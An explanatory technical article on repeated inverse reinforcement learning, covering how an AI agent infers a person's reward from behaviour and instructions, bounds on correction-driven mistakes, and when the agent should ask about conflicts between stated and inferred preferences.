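# When an AI agent should ask about conflicting preferences: active querying in repeated inverse reinforcement learning

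## Stated goals, inferred preferences and the reward function

An AI agent that acts for a person can learn what the person wants from what they say and what they do. Learning from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses a standard machine learning problem. The agent observes the person's choices and infers the goal behind them. Words and behaviour often agree. When they don't, the agent either resolves the conflict itself or asks the person.

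Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give a small example of this kind. Alice says that she wants avocado toast, the healthy option, but she almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from language may confidently infer that she prefers the toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong. Alice may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat well and choose cake in moments of weakness. The agent has the same evidence in either case and must decide whether to serve toast, serve cake or talk to Alice first.

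Disagreements like this also occur in experiments. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between new pairs. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and one that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%. The first two agents made different predictions in a quarter of cases. The earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest.

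Much of the average gap came from the difficulty of writing good instructions, since an agent reached 73% when it worked from a language model's written description of the same choices. But Ellis and Huang scored every agent against people's later choices, which is reasonable for small bets. In Alice's case, this measure would favour cake from the start because it counts a lapse as a preference. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when something like impatience makes what they choose differ from what they say.

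### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the action leads to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find a good policy for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to infer the reward function from the person's policy, or a sample of it.

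Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is some measurable property of a state, such as a price, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the features of state s, and the weights θ measure how much the person cares about each. Abbeel and Ng made the same assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their example was driving, where people find it hard to write down exactly how one aim trades off against another. The assumption reduces what a person wants to a short list of numbers.

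A second example from the 2021 paper has two features, cost and duration. A digital assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice: ($1, 9h), ($2, 5h), ($6, 2h) or ($9, 1h). Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which is represented by the weights (−1, −9) on cost and duration. This is the stated specification, the goal that the person has explicitly given the agent. In the past, though, she has usually preferred cheaper flights, and the assistant has estimated the weights (−9, −1) from those choices. These weights are the inferred reward.

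| Flight | Score under the stated specification (−1, −9) | Score under the inferred reward (−9, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 |

For the two-hour flight, the stated specification gives (−1 × 6) + (−9 × 2) = −24. Every score is negative because price and flight time both lower it, so the best flight is the one with the score closest to zero. The $9 flight ranks first under Alice's stated preferences and last under those inferred from her history, while the $1 flight ranks last under the first and first under the second.

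Multiplying both weights by ten would make every score ten times larger but leave the ranking unchanged. The ratio of the cost weight to the time weight determines the ranking. This ratio is the number of extra hours Alice would travel to save one dollar, which is nine under the inferred reward and one ninth (a little under seven minutes) under the stated specification.

The words "the shortest flight" do not specify the number nine. Any weights under which Alice would pay more than $3 to save an hour lead to the same one-hour flight, so an agent that turns a sentence into a reward function adds precision the speaker did not supply. The agent also has to choose the features, and people often describe what they want in other terms. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI answers with the ratings the same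 people gave to 29,347 answers. People who put a high priority on an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on a text measure of it. Concrete requests were more informative about ratings, as people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Some of the apparent gap between words and behaviour may therefore come from the agent's choice of features.

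### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the assistant watches Alice take the $1 flight, and she has chosen perfectly. The next cheapest flight costs a dollar more and saves four hours, so her exchange rate must be at least four hours per dollar. It could be five, nine or a hundred. A reward function that scores every flight at zero also fits her choice, because it makes all flights equally good.

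The remaining uncertainty does no harm while the same four flights are on offer. If the choice is instead between a $3 flight of eight hours and a $4 flight of one hour, Alice takes the $4 flight if a dollar is worth five hours to her, and the $3 flight if it is worth nine. Two reward functions that implied the same choices in everything the assistant had seen now lead to different bookings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for the standard models of how people choose. The ambiguity is harmless while the agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but good behaviour is not guaranteed in a new one.

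Ng and Russell recognized this problem when they introduced IRL to machine learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts by describing the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Watching for longer does not shrink that set. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two reward functions that lead to the same policy also generate the same data, so no method that uses only the data can tell them apart. Different tasks can help, as the second pair of flights does by separating five hours from nine. This is one motive for repeated IRL, in which an agent serves the same person over many tasks (Amin, Jiang and Singh, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

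### Beliefs and the noisily rational person

Since behaviour rarely singles out one reward function, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the person's possible reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for this with a system of four states. From one of them, s₁, the expert's preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The action makes sense whether the expert is after s₁, s₂ or s₃. The agent starts with a prior belief and updates it after each observed action using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to reward functions that make the action more likely.

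To apply the rule, the agent needs a model of how choices arise from rewards. Perfect choice is too strict an assumption, because a single slip by the person would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual alternative is a noisily rational person, also called Boltzmann-rational, who chooses better options more often but not always. For a one-step choice such as a flight, the probability of choosing option a is

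P(a | r) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person approaches perfect choice. Slips are common between options of nearly equal value and rare where the difference is large.

If β = 0.1 and Alice's true weights are (−9, −1), then under the model she chooses the $1 flight 61% of the time, the $2 flight 37% of the time and one of the two faster flights less than 2% of the time. If her true weights are instead (−1, −9), she chooses the $2 flight only about 3% of the time. An agent that starts with a probability of 50% for each of these two reward functions should raise its probability for (−9, −1) to about 92% after seeing her choose the $2 flight.

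The same calculation applies to what a person says. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat an instruction as a choice among the things the person could have said, and assume that people tend to pick words that lead to good outcomes. When Alice says "shortest flight", she therefore gives evidence about her reward function, just as she does when she books a flight, and an agent can update on both.

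Several arguments support the exponential form. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond their settling for options that are good enough on average. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that with three or more options it follows from requiring that better options are more likely to be chosen and that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. Pitis offers these requirements as rules for designing agents, not as a description of people. The second requirement also fails when options resemble each other. If a booking site lists the $1 flight twice, the formula raises Alice's chance of taking it from 61% to 76%, although she has no new reason to want it.

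Two further weaknesses matter more for cases like Alice's. First, doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the agent cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully. Second, the model treats errors as random, but a weakness for cake causes systematic errors. If each slice Alice eats triples the odds the agent gives to her preferring cake, five slices multiply those odds by 243. If the slices were lapses, the agent has grown more confident in a false conclusion.

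Misspecification is an error in the agent's model of how a person's words or behaviour relate to what they want. Both stories about Alice are examples, since the model of her speech is wrong if she spoke to impress her friends, and the model of her eating is wrong if she gives in to temptation. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some of these errors and very sensitive to others. Even a mild error about how heavily the person discounts the future can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

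### Demonstrations, corrections and queries

The person can also give the agent information on purpose, and it matters when this happens and who starts it. In a demonstration, the person does the task while the agent watches. If Alice books the $6 flight herself, and chooses well, the agent learns that she would travel between 20 and 45 extra minutes to save a dollar.

A correction comes after the agent has acted. Say the assistant books the $1 flight and Alice tells it to find something better. The assistant can infer little more than that her exchange rate is below four hours per dollar, and if the ticket was nonrefundable, she has lost the fare. Demonstrations and corrections can overlap. In the repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues, the person demonstrates the right behaviour only after the agent has fallen short, so each demonstration is also a correction.

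Researchers differ over how much to read into a correction. Some treat the corrected behaviour as a partial demonstration of what the person wanted. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) more cautiously turns corrections into pairwise comparisons between behaviours. What an agent can infer also depends on what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A demonstration shows both that the rug is bad and that the goal is good, because the person could have gone anywhere. A correction to the robot's path shows only that the rug is bad, because every path the person could have corrected it to ends at the goal. The agent often has to guess what the alternatives were. If Alice booked the $2 flight on a site that did not list the faster ones, her booking shows much less about her preferences than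 the assistant would suppose.

A query is a question the agent asks the person before it acts. The assistant might show Alice the $2 and $6 flights and ask which she prefers. If she answers accurately, her reply shows whether her exchange rate is above or below 45 minutes per dollar before anyone buys a ticket. The robot in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) learns from all three sources, and in one version it chooses questions to gain as much information as possible. When the agent asks a query, it picks the options and so decides which reward functions the answer can rule out, whereas with demonstrations and corrections it has to take whatever evidence the person provides.

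## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning: learning from surprises

An agent that learns from one person's corrections should need fewer of them over time. To make this idea precise, Amin and colleagues ask how many surprises there can be in total, where a surprise, or mistake, is a task on which the agent does noticeably worse than the person would have.

### A personal reward and a task reward

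In every task, the person wants to maximize the sum of two rewards:

Y = θ⋆ + R

The agent knows the task reward R, which changes from task to task, but has to learn the personal reward θ⋆, which stays the same. For example, on a working day someone might fetch coffee, drive to the office and meet colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but the same concerns about health, money and the law apply to all of them.

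The main example in the 2017 paper is a self-driving car that has to park. R rewards the car for parallel parking. A car that maximizes R alone may park perfectly but box in the cars next to it. Courtesy to other drivers belongs to θ⋆, since it matters on every trip and is hard to write down. The person cannot tell the agent θ⋆ directly, but can judge the agent's behaviour and demonstrate something better.

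R is the closest thing in this model to a stated specification. The person wants the sum of R and θ⋆, so the two do not conflict as Alice's words and her cake-eating do. The instruction to park was incomplete, and the agent has to learn the rest, which is θ⋆.

In the flight example, multiplying all of Alice's weights by ten changed nothing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational. Adding a known task reward R makes the size of θ⋆ matter, because a person who minds boxing in a neighbour ten times as much will give up ten times as much task reward to avoid it. The only ambiguity that no task can remove is a constant added to every state's personal reward. Amin and colleagues eliminate it by fixing the personal reward of one reference state at zero, and they assume that all the others lie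 between −1 and 1.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

Learning is fast if the agent can give the person any task and watch what they do. Amin and colleagues use a simple task. In every state except the reference state, the person can either stay for good or move to the reference state, where the reward is zero. The person stays in state s only if θ⋆(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaves only if it is at most zero. The agent sets R(s), so it can compare θ⋆(s) with any number it chooses.

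Suppose a state's true personal reward is 0.3, and the agent initially knows only that the value is between −1 and 1. In each round, the agent sets the task reward to cancel the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Task reward | Person's total reward | What the person does | Remaining range for θ⋆(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
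| −0.375 | −0.075 | Leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After four rounds, the agent's best guess is the midpoint, 0.3125, which is off by at most 0.0625. Each round halves the range, so log₂(1/ε) rounds reduce the error to ε. The agent therefore needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, meaning at most a constant multiple of log(1/ε). This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because the agent runs the search in all of them at once, so ten demonstrations are enough to learn a thousand personal rewards to within 0.001.

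But each of those demonstrations has to show what the person would do from every starting state, which means a thousand decisions to stay or leave. The tasks are also artificial. To use this method for parking, the car would have to offer its owner bonuses for boxing in a neighbour and watch which ones they took. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agent choose any task is a strong assumption. They also compare the method to preference elicitation, where the agent asks questions, but their agent learns only from behaviour.

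### When the tasks are arbitrary

An assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even an order chosen by an opponent who wants the agent to fail. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise, the person is satisfied and demonstrates nothing.

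The agent may never learn θ⋆ this way, for instance if the same task comes up every day. This is harmless, since the agent only needs to avoid surprises.

Each option in a task has a list x of d features, and its value is again a weighted sum of them, written (θ⋆ + R)·x. The absolute values in x add up to at most 1. In a task with many steps, x can record how much of the time a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The agent then works as follows:

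1. It starts with all the personal rewards that lie between −1 and 1 on every feature. These form a cube, which it wraps in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains it.
2. In each task, it acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were the true personal reward, and takes the best option under c + R.
3. If the person is not surprised, it leaves the ellipsoid alone.
4. After a surprise, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, keeps the half that fits the demonstration, and wraps that half in a new smallest ellipsoid.

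With one feature, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the feature is boxing in a neighbour, the person's true reward for it is −0.8, and the tolerance is 0.1. The car can take a tight space that boxes someone in or a loose one that does not, and the task reward is 0.4 higher for the tight space. The centre of the interval is 0, so the car takes the tight space. To the person, the tight space is worth −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and the loose space is worth 0. The loss of 0.4 exceeds the tolerance, so it counts as a surprise. The person then parks in the loose space, and the car keeps the interval from −1 to 0.

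The interval's new centre is −0.5, and the car would now handle the same task correctly. If a later task offers 0.6 for the tight space, the car takes it and loses 0.2, a second surprise. The interval then runs from −1 to −0.5, with its centre at −0.75. The estimate is now off by only 0.05, so no choice between two such spaces can surprise this person again.

The general proof shows that every surprise shrinks the ellipsoid by a minimum proportion without ever removing θ⋆. Let Δ be the features of the demonstrated option minus those of the agent's option. The person was surprised, so (θ⋆ + R)·Δ > ε. The agent took the best option under c + R, so (c + R)·Δ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

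(θ⋆ − c)·Δ > ε.

The agent keeps every candidate θ for which (θ − c)·Δ ≥ 0, including θ⋆. The task reward cancels out of this condition, which is why the opponent can choose it freely. By a standard result about ellipsoids, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. With two features, each surprise removes at least 15% of the volume.

The volume cannot shrink forever. Any candidate the agent discards has (θ − c)·Δ < 0, and therefore (θ⋆ − θ)·Δ > ε. Since the absolute values in Δ add up to at most 2, the discarded candidate must differ from θ⋆ by more than ε/2 on some feature. All closer candidates survive. Even if θ⋆ is at a corner of the original cube, the survivors include a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the number of surprises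 M:

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

The logarithm is natural. With two features and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent can have at most 48 surprises. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit only to 76, but going from two features to ten at the original tolerance raises it to 1,064. The limit does not depend on the number of tasks. It also does not determine when surprises will occur, so more may come even after a long run without one.

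### Can an agent do better?

Some surprises are unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that for any agent there is a person and a series of tasks that cause at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises on average. The opponent offers a choice between doing nothing and an option that involves a single feature, and sets the task reward so that the agent's remaining range for the total is centred on zero. The agent can then do little better than guess. After one pass through the features, it has made about d/2 mistakes and its ranges are half as wide. The opponent can repeat this until the ranges are about as narrow as the tolerance. The ranges halve as they do in the table above, but here the agent makes errors in the process.

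This lower limit grows with d, while the ellipsoid limit grows slightly faster than d², which leaves room for better algorithms. Much of the later work on similar problems is called online inverse linear optimization. A learner recommends an option, then sees an expert's choice, and must keep its total loss low. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a hospital resident who sees which treatment the senior doctor picks for each patient but never hears the reasons.

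*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) reduced this problem to a game in which the learner names a point and finds out on which side of it the hidden reward lies, the same kind of cut the ellipsoid algorithm makes. In September 2026, Sakaue proved in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that the expected total loss can stay below a constant times √d for any number of tasks, which is the best possible growth, but the method had no useful limit on its running time. A month later, Gupta and colleagues achieved the same growth with an efficient method whose total loss is always below 13√d. Their method also lets the learner drop the influence of older cuts when its estimate moves far from where it made them.

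Gupta and colleagues do not discuss repeated IRL or include a separate task reward, but their argument extends to it because R cancels out as before. On the scale that Amin and colleagues use, the total loss over all surprises would stay below 12.75d. Each surprise adds more than ε to that loss, so there would be fewer than 12.75d/ε surprises. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit for two features is 255, much worse than the ellipsoid limit of 48. For a hundred features, it is 12,750, while the ellipsoid limit is about 121,000. The newer method therefore gives a better guarantee when there are many features and the tolerance is not too strict.

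All the limits above grow without bound as the tolerance approaches zero, but *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that a learner makes only finitely many mistakes, however small, when the options have bounded whole-number features and the best option is always unique. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a result for a finite list of N candidate rewards that mark each action as acceptable or not. A learner that sees an acceptable action after every task makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten for a list of 1,024. The person never has to judge the learner's actions but must demonstrate an acceptable one after every task.

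### Recovering the reward from everyday behaviour

An agent that rarely surprises the person may still not know θ⋆. Amin and colleagues do prove that if no possible task could surprise the person any more, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ⋆ on every feature. This is because a task's reward could exactly cancel the centre, leaving the agent indifferent between all options. If its estimate of some feature were off by more than ε, it could then pick a bad option. But the agent cannot bring about the tasks that would expose its remaining errors.

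The agent has more control if the options stay fixed and it can choose the task reward, but some rewards still remain hidden. If all four of Alice's flights cost the same, no bonus for speed will show how much she cares about money. Amin and colleagues measure how much the options vary in their least varied direction, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse as this number falls. In the simplest case, with two options and one feature, their formula gives an error of at most the tolerance ε divided by the difference between the options. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 and a difference of 0.1 leave an error of up to 0.1.

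So far, each demonstration has revealed a whole policy, but a real person is more likely to watch the agent do a task once and show it one better way. Amin and colleagues adapt the algorithm to this case. The person objects when an action is more than ε worse than the best action available at that moment, and takes over from the state where the agent went wrong. Starting again from the beginning would be less useful, because the person might never reach that state.

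A single demonstration may also be unrepresentative if the environment is random. The agent therefore collects a batch of mistakes and makes one cut based on their average. The limit on mistakes now grows roughly as d²/ε² and holds only with high probability. Halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the limit, whereas with complete policies it added only a fixed number of mistakes.

### What the person has to get right

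These guarantees require a person who notices every loss above the tolerance and then demonstrates the best option. Amin and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect the person to notice, since they only have to say whether the result is good enough, and an error that nobody notices arguably should not count as a mistake. This argument is less convincing when harm shows up late or affects someone else. For example, the car's owner may never hear that the neighbour missed an appointment.

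The second requirement can be relaxed. In the analysis by Gupta and colleagues, the demonstrated option only has to be at least as good as the agent's, as long as losses are measured against what the person did. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) allows for worse demonstrations, but its guarantee weakens as the person's total losses grow. But in the original ellipsoid algorithm, a single demonstration that is worse than the agent's choice can permanently remove θ⋆.

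The agent also has to know exactly what the task is worth to the person. Suppose the car has narrowed the personal reward for boxing someone in to the interval from −0.5 to 0, and the true value is −0.2. The car believes the tight space is worth an extra 0.4, but today the person has plenty of time and the space is worth nothing extra. Using the interval's midpoint as its estimate, the car takes the tight space because −0.25 + 0.4 is positive. The person loses 0.2, objects, and parks in the loose space. The car concludes that the personal reward is below −0.25 and discards the true value, because it treats an error in the task reward as evidence about the person's general preferences. If such errors continue, the number of surprises may eventually exceed the proven limit. That would show that some assumption is false, but not which one.

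Woodworth and colleagues dropped two of these assumptions in a version for assistive robots. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, considered it unrealistic to expect a patient to supply an optimal demonstration whenever a robot errs. Their robot only watches the person carry out various tasks. It also does not know how much each task matters to them, so the total reward in task i becomes

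θ + kᵢRᵢ,

where the robot has to infer both the personal reward θ and the weight kᵢ. Among the many combinations that fit, the method prefers small personal rewards and weights close to a positive default. It looks for a combination under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives, by a wider margin the more they differ from it, and it tolerates some exceptions because people are not perfect.

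Woodworth and colleagues tested the method with four people aged 20 to 24. In about ten short sessions over a week, they did exercises to prevent repetitive strain injury. A robot showed them a physical therapist's advice for each session before they chose freely among 16 exercises. The method treated this advice as the task reward. Its predictions of how long people would exercise improved with data from more sessions, though the later gains were smaller. It also inferred that one participant liked to stand and preferred exercises for the back.

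This is weak evidence that the robot learned what the participants wanted. The study had no independent measure of their preferences, and four healthy students do not represent patients well. The inferred personal rewards stabilized after about six rounds of computation, which shows only that the calculation converged. The robot also did not choose exercises for anyone, so the study could not count surprises, and the method does not guarantee a limit on how many could occur.

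Neither version lets the agent ask anything before it acts. Amin and colleagues do not model conflicts between a stated specification and an inferred reward, and their agent always acts on the sum of the task reward and its current estimate.

### Why a limit on surprises does not limit questions

An agent cannot get by with 48 questions by asking only before each potential surprise, because which tasks would surprise the person depends on θ⋆, which the agent does not know. The proof also relies on the agent having been wrong. Its error shows that the true reward lies on one side of the centre, so the agent can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. If it asks about a task that it would have got right, the demonstrated option is the one it was going to choose, so Δ is zero and the agent cannot cut the ellipsoid.

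A careful agent could still use the answer to rule out some candidates, but perhaps very few. Suppose the parking car has a tolerance of 0.1 and must never risk a surprise. It has to ask whenever each space could leave the person more than 0.1 worse off under some remaining candidate. Its owner strongly dislikes boxing people in, with a personal reward close to −1. In the first task, the tight space carries a penalty of just under 0.9. Only someone who enjoyed boxing people in would take that space, but the car has not ruled this out, so it asks. The answer removes about a twentieth of the interval. The next task has a penalty of just under 0.8, so the car asks again, and so on.

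In this order, the car asks about 18 questions before it can always act safely. If it had acted on the centre of its interval instead, it would have got most of these tasks right. It could never have had more than four surprises in tasks of this kind, because each surprise halves the interval. With a tolerance of 0.001, the figures are about 2,000 questions and ten surprises.

Learning theorists have studied the same difference in a more general form. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a learner that must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then observe the answer. The learner may not give wrong answers, apart from a small probability of failure, so the aim is to limit how often it says "I don't know". These papers on prediction do not discuss repeated IRL, and Amin and colleagues do not cite them. The connection is an inference from the definitions,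 which treats "I don't know" as a question to the person.

Any such learner can become one that makes mistakes by guessing whenever it would have said "I don't know", and the same limit then applies to its mistakes. But a limit on mistakes does not guarantee the same limit on "I don't know" answers. Suppose a person objects to exactly one item in a catalogue of 1,024. An agent that assumes every item is acceptable makes one mistake and then knows which item it is, while an agent that is never allowed to be wrong may have to ask about 1,023 items. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses an example of this form and shows that allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions.

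Their method keeps a pool of candidate rules for the person's yes-or-no answers. Say there are 1,024 candidates and the agent may make one mistake. If fewer than 32 of them disagree with the majority about a case, the agent goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and the agent can safely ask from then on. If at least 32 candidates are on each side, the agent asks, and the answer removes at least 32 of them. This can happen at most 32 times, so the agent needs at most 64 questions in total. If the agent may make k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1) times the (k + 1)th root of the number of candidates.

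| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

The last row comes from always following the majority, since each mistake then removes at least half of the pool. Sayedi and colleagues extend the idea to rules that weigh features linearly, which most resemble the rewards in repeated IRL. The agent samples from the remaining weights to estimate what share of them favours each answer. It acts if nearly all of them agree and asks if both shares are large enough. Unlike the parking car, it doesn't have to ask about tiny parts of the interval. But it also acts against small minorities of candidates, which is dangerous if one of them predicts a disaster. Weighing the stakes requires the value of information, which measures how much an answer would improve the outcome.

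The form of the answer also affects how much the agent learns. Li and colleagues describe an agent that learns the cost of routes, where each cost is a weighted sum of d known features. If it is told exact costs, it needs to say "I don't know" at most d times, because after d independent answers it can calculate the rest. A person who demonstrates the better of two options gives the agent much less information. Their example also shows the danger of guessing when no person is there to object. One set of weights fits every cost the agent has seen and predicts 13 for its usual route and 14 for another. The other route actually costs 12, but the agent never learns this because it never tries that route.

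Learning from surprises is unsafe in tasks where a single mistake may be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces such tasks and can consult a mentor before it acts. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm asks less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

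## What counts as a conflict and how an agent can detect one

Before an agent can decide whether to ask about a conflict, it has to notice one. A conflict is a case in which the stated specification and the inferred reward recommend different actions, and the difference matters under at least one of them. To check for one, the agent finds a_S, the best available option under the stated specification r_S, and a_I, the best available option under the inferred reward r_I. It then calculates how much each reward would lose if the agent followed the other:

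Regret under the stated specification = r_S(a_S) − r_S(a_I)

Regret under the inferred reward = r_I(a_I) − r_I(a_S)

The two sources conflict if either regret exceeds a set tolerance.

Of the four flights, the $9 flight is best under Alice's stated specification, and the $1 flight is best under the reward inferred from her history. If the assistant follows the wrong reward, the flight it picks scores −82 instead of −18, a loss of 64 points whichever reward is wrong. Now suppose that the only flights are ($2, 2h) and ($5, 6h). The first scores −20 under both rewards, while the second scores −59 under the stated specification and −51 under the inferred reward. The two rewards differ as much as before, but the $2 flight is best under both, so the assistant doesn't need to ask Alice which one is right.

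Two rewards that lead to different choices are not necessarily in conflict either. If one flight costs ten cents more than another and is six minutes shorter, the two rewards favor different flights, but the wrong choice loses only 0.8 points. Asking Alice could easily take more of her time than the answer is worth.

The two regrets can also differ greatly in size. Between ($1, 5h) and ($2, 1h), the cheaper flight scores 5 points higher under the inferred reward, while the faster one scores 35 points higher under the stated specification. With a tolerance of 10, an assistant that checked only the inferred reward would miss the conflict.

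### Ambiguity and numerical difference

A single source can be ambiguous. If Alice asks for the shortest flight, she may mean the least time in the air or the earliest arrival, and her history may show which. A conflict requires a second source, and each source can be clear by itself. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. "Cheapest" is clear, but the request conflicts with the traveller's history if they have always paid to avoid long layovers. If the agent knows nothing about the traveller, the request may be incomplete, but the agent has no second source to compare it with.

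The same distinction applies when each source gives only a range. On the four flights, "the shortest" fits anyone who would pay more than $3 to save an hour. If Alice's history showed only that she would pay less than $4 to save an hour, values between $3 and $4 would fit both sources. But if she once refused to pay $1 to save four hours, she values an hour at less than 25 cents, and no value fits both.

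The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of conflict. Skalse and Abate explain that two reward functions can be far apart and rank all policies the same way, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. The weights (−1, −9) and (−10, −90) are about 81 units apart but always lead to the same booking, while Alice's two conflicting rewards are only about 11 units apart. The weights (−0.01, −0.09) and (0.01, 0.09) are only 0.18 units apart, but they rank policies in opposite orders because the second set describes someone who enjoys paying and waiting.

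*STARC* (2023) develops better measures, which ignore differences that never affect the ranking of policies and relate the remaining difference to worst-case regret. They are useful for judging how dangerous a wrong reward could be in general, but they don't show whether Alice's two rewards conflict over today's flights, because the worst case may involve unavailable options.

### Comparing what each reward recommends

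The simplest test checks whether the two rewards have the same best action. It takes little computation, but it treats a six-minute difference like an eight-hour one. It also misses any error that the sources share, a risk Krasheninnikov and colleagues note for methods that trust behaviour on which both rewards agree. For example, if both of a robot's rewards give a higher value to washing the dishes with soap, the robot has no reason to ask about soap, even if one of the pans should never be washed with it.

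Regret accounts for the stakes, but the agent needs a common scale to compare regret under different rewards. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes, multiplying a reward by ten turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10. In Alice's case, the two losses are both 64 points only because of how the assistant scaled the weights. In dollars, the wrong flight costs $64 under the stated specification, where an hour is worth $9, but only about $7 under the inferred reward. In hours, the loss is about 7 under the stated specification and 64 under the inferred reward.

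The same work considers a proportional regret, meant to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. This measure doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but it also doesn't show how much is at stake. When there are only two options, the worse one always has a proportional regret of 1, even if the two differ by only ten cents and six minutes. In repeated IRL, the known task reward provides a common unit. In other settings, the designer has to choose a unit, and the choice affects which disagreements count as conflicts.

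### When no reward explains the evidence

Both of these tests take the two rewards as given. A different approach checks whether any reward the agent can represent explains the person's behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed such a test for a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

Most methods fix β, the reliability of a noisily rational person's choices, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights θ, giving every candidate θ the same length so that the values of β are comparable. A candidate that explains the behaviour well has a high most likely β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every candidate, the person seems to act almost at random whichever reward the robot assumes, and the robot probably lacks a feature the person cares about. Bobu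 and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should then stop and ask.

The assistant can use the same idea to detect Alice's conflict. Suppose she has booked the $1 flight once and now asks for the shortest flight, which the assistant treats as a choice of the $9 flight. With β = 0.1, this pair of choices has a probability of about 0.0006 under either of her two rewards. Someone choosing at random would make the same pair of choices one time in sixteen, about a hundred times as often. For any weights under which Alice dislikes both paying and waiting, the best-fitting β is 0.

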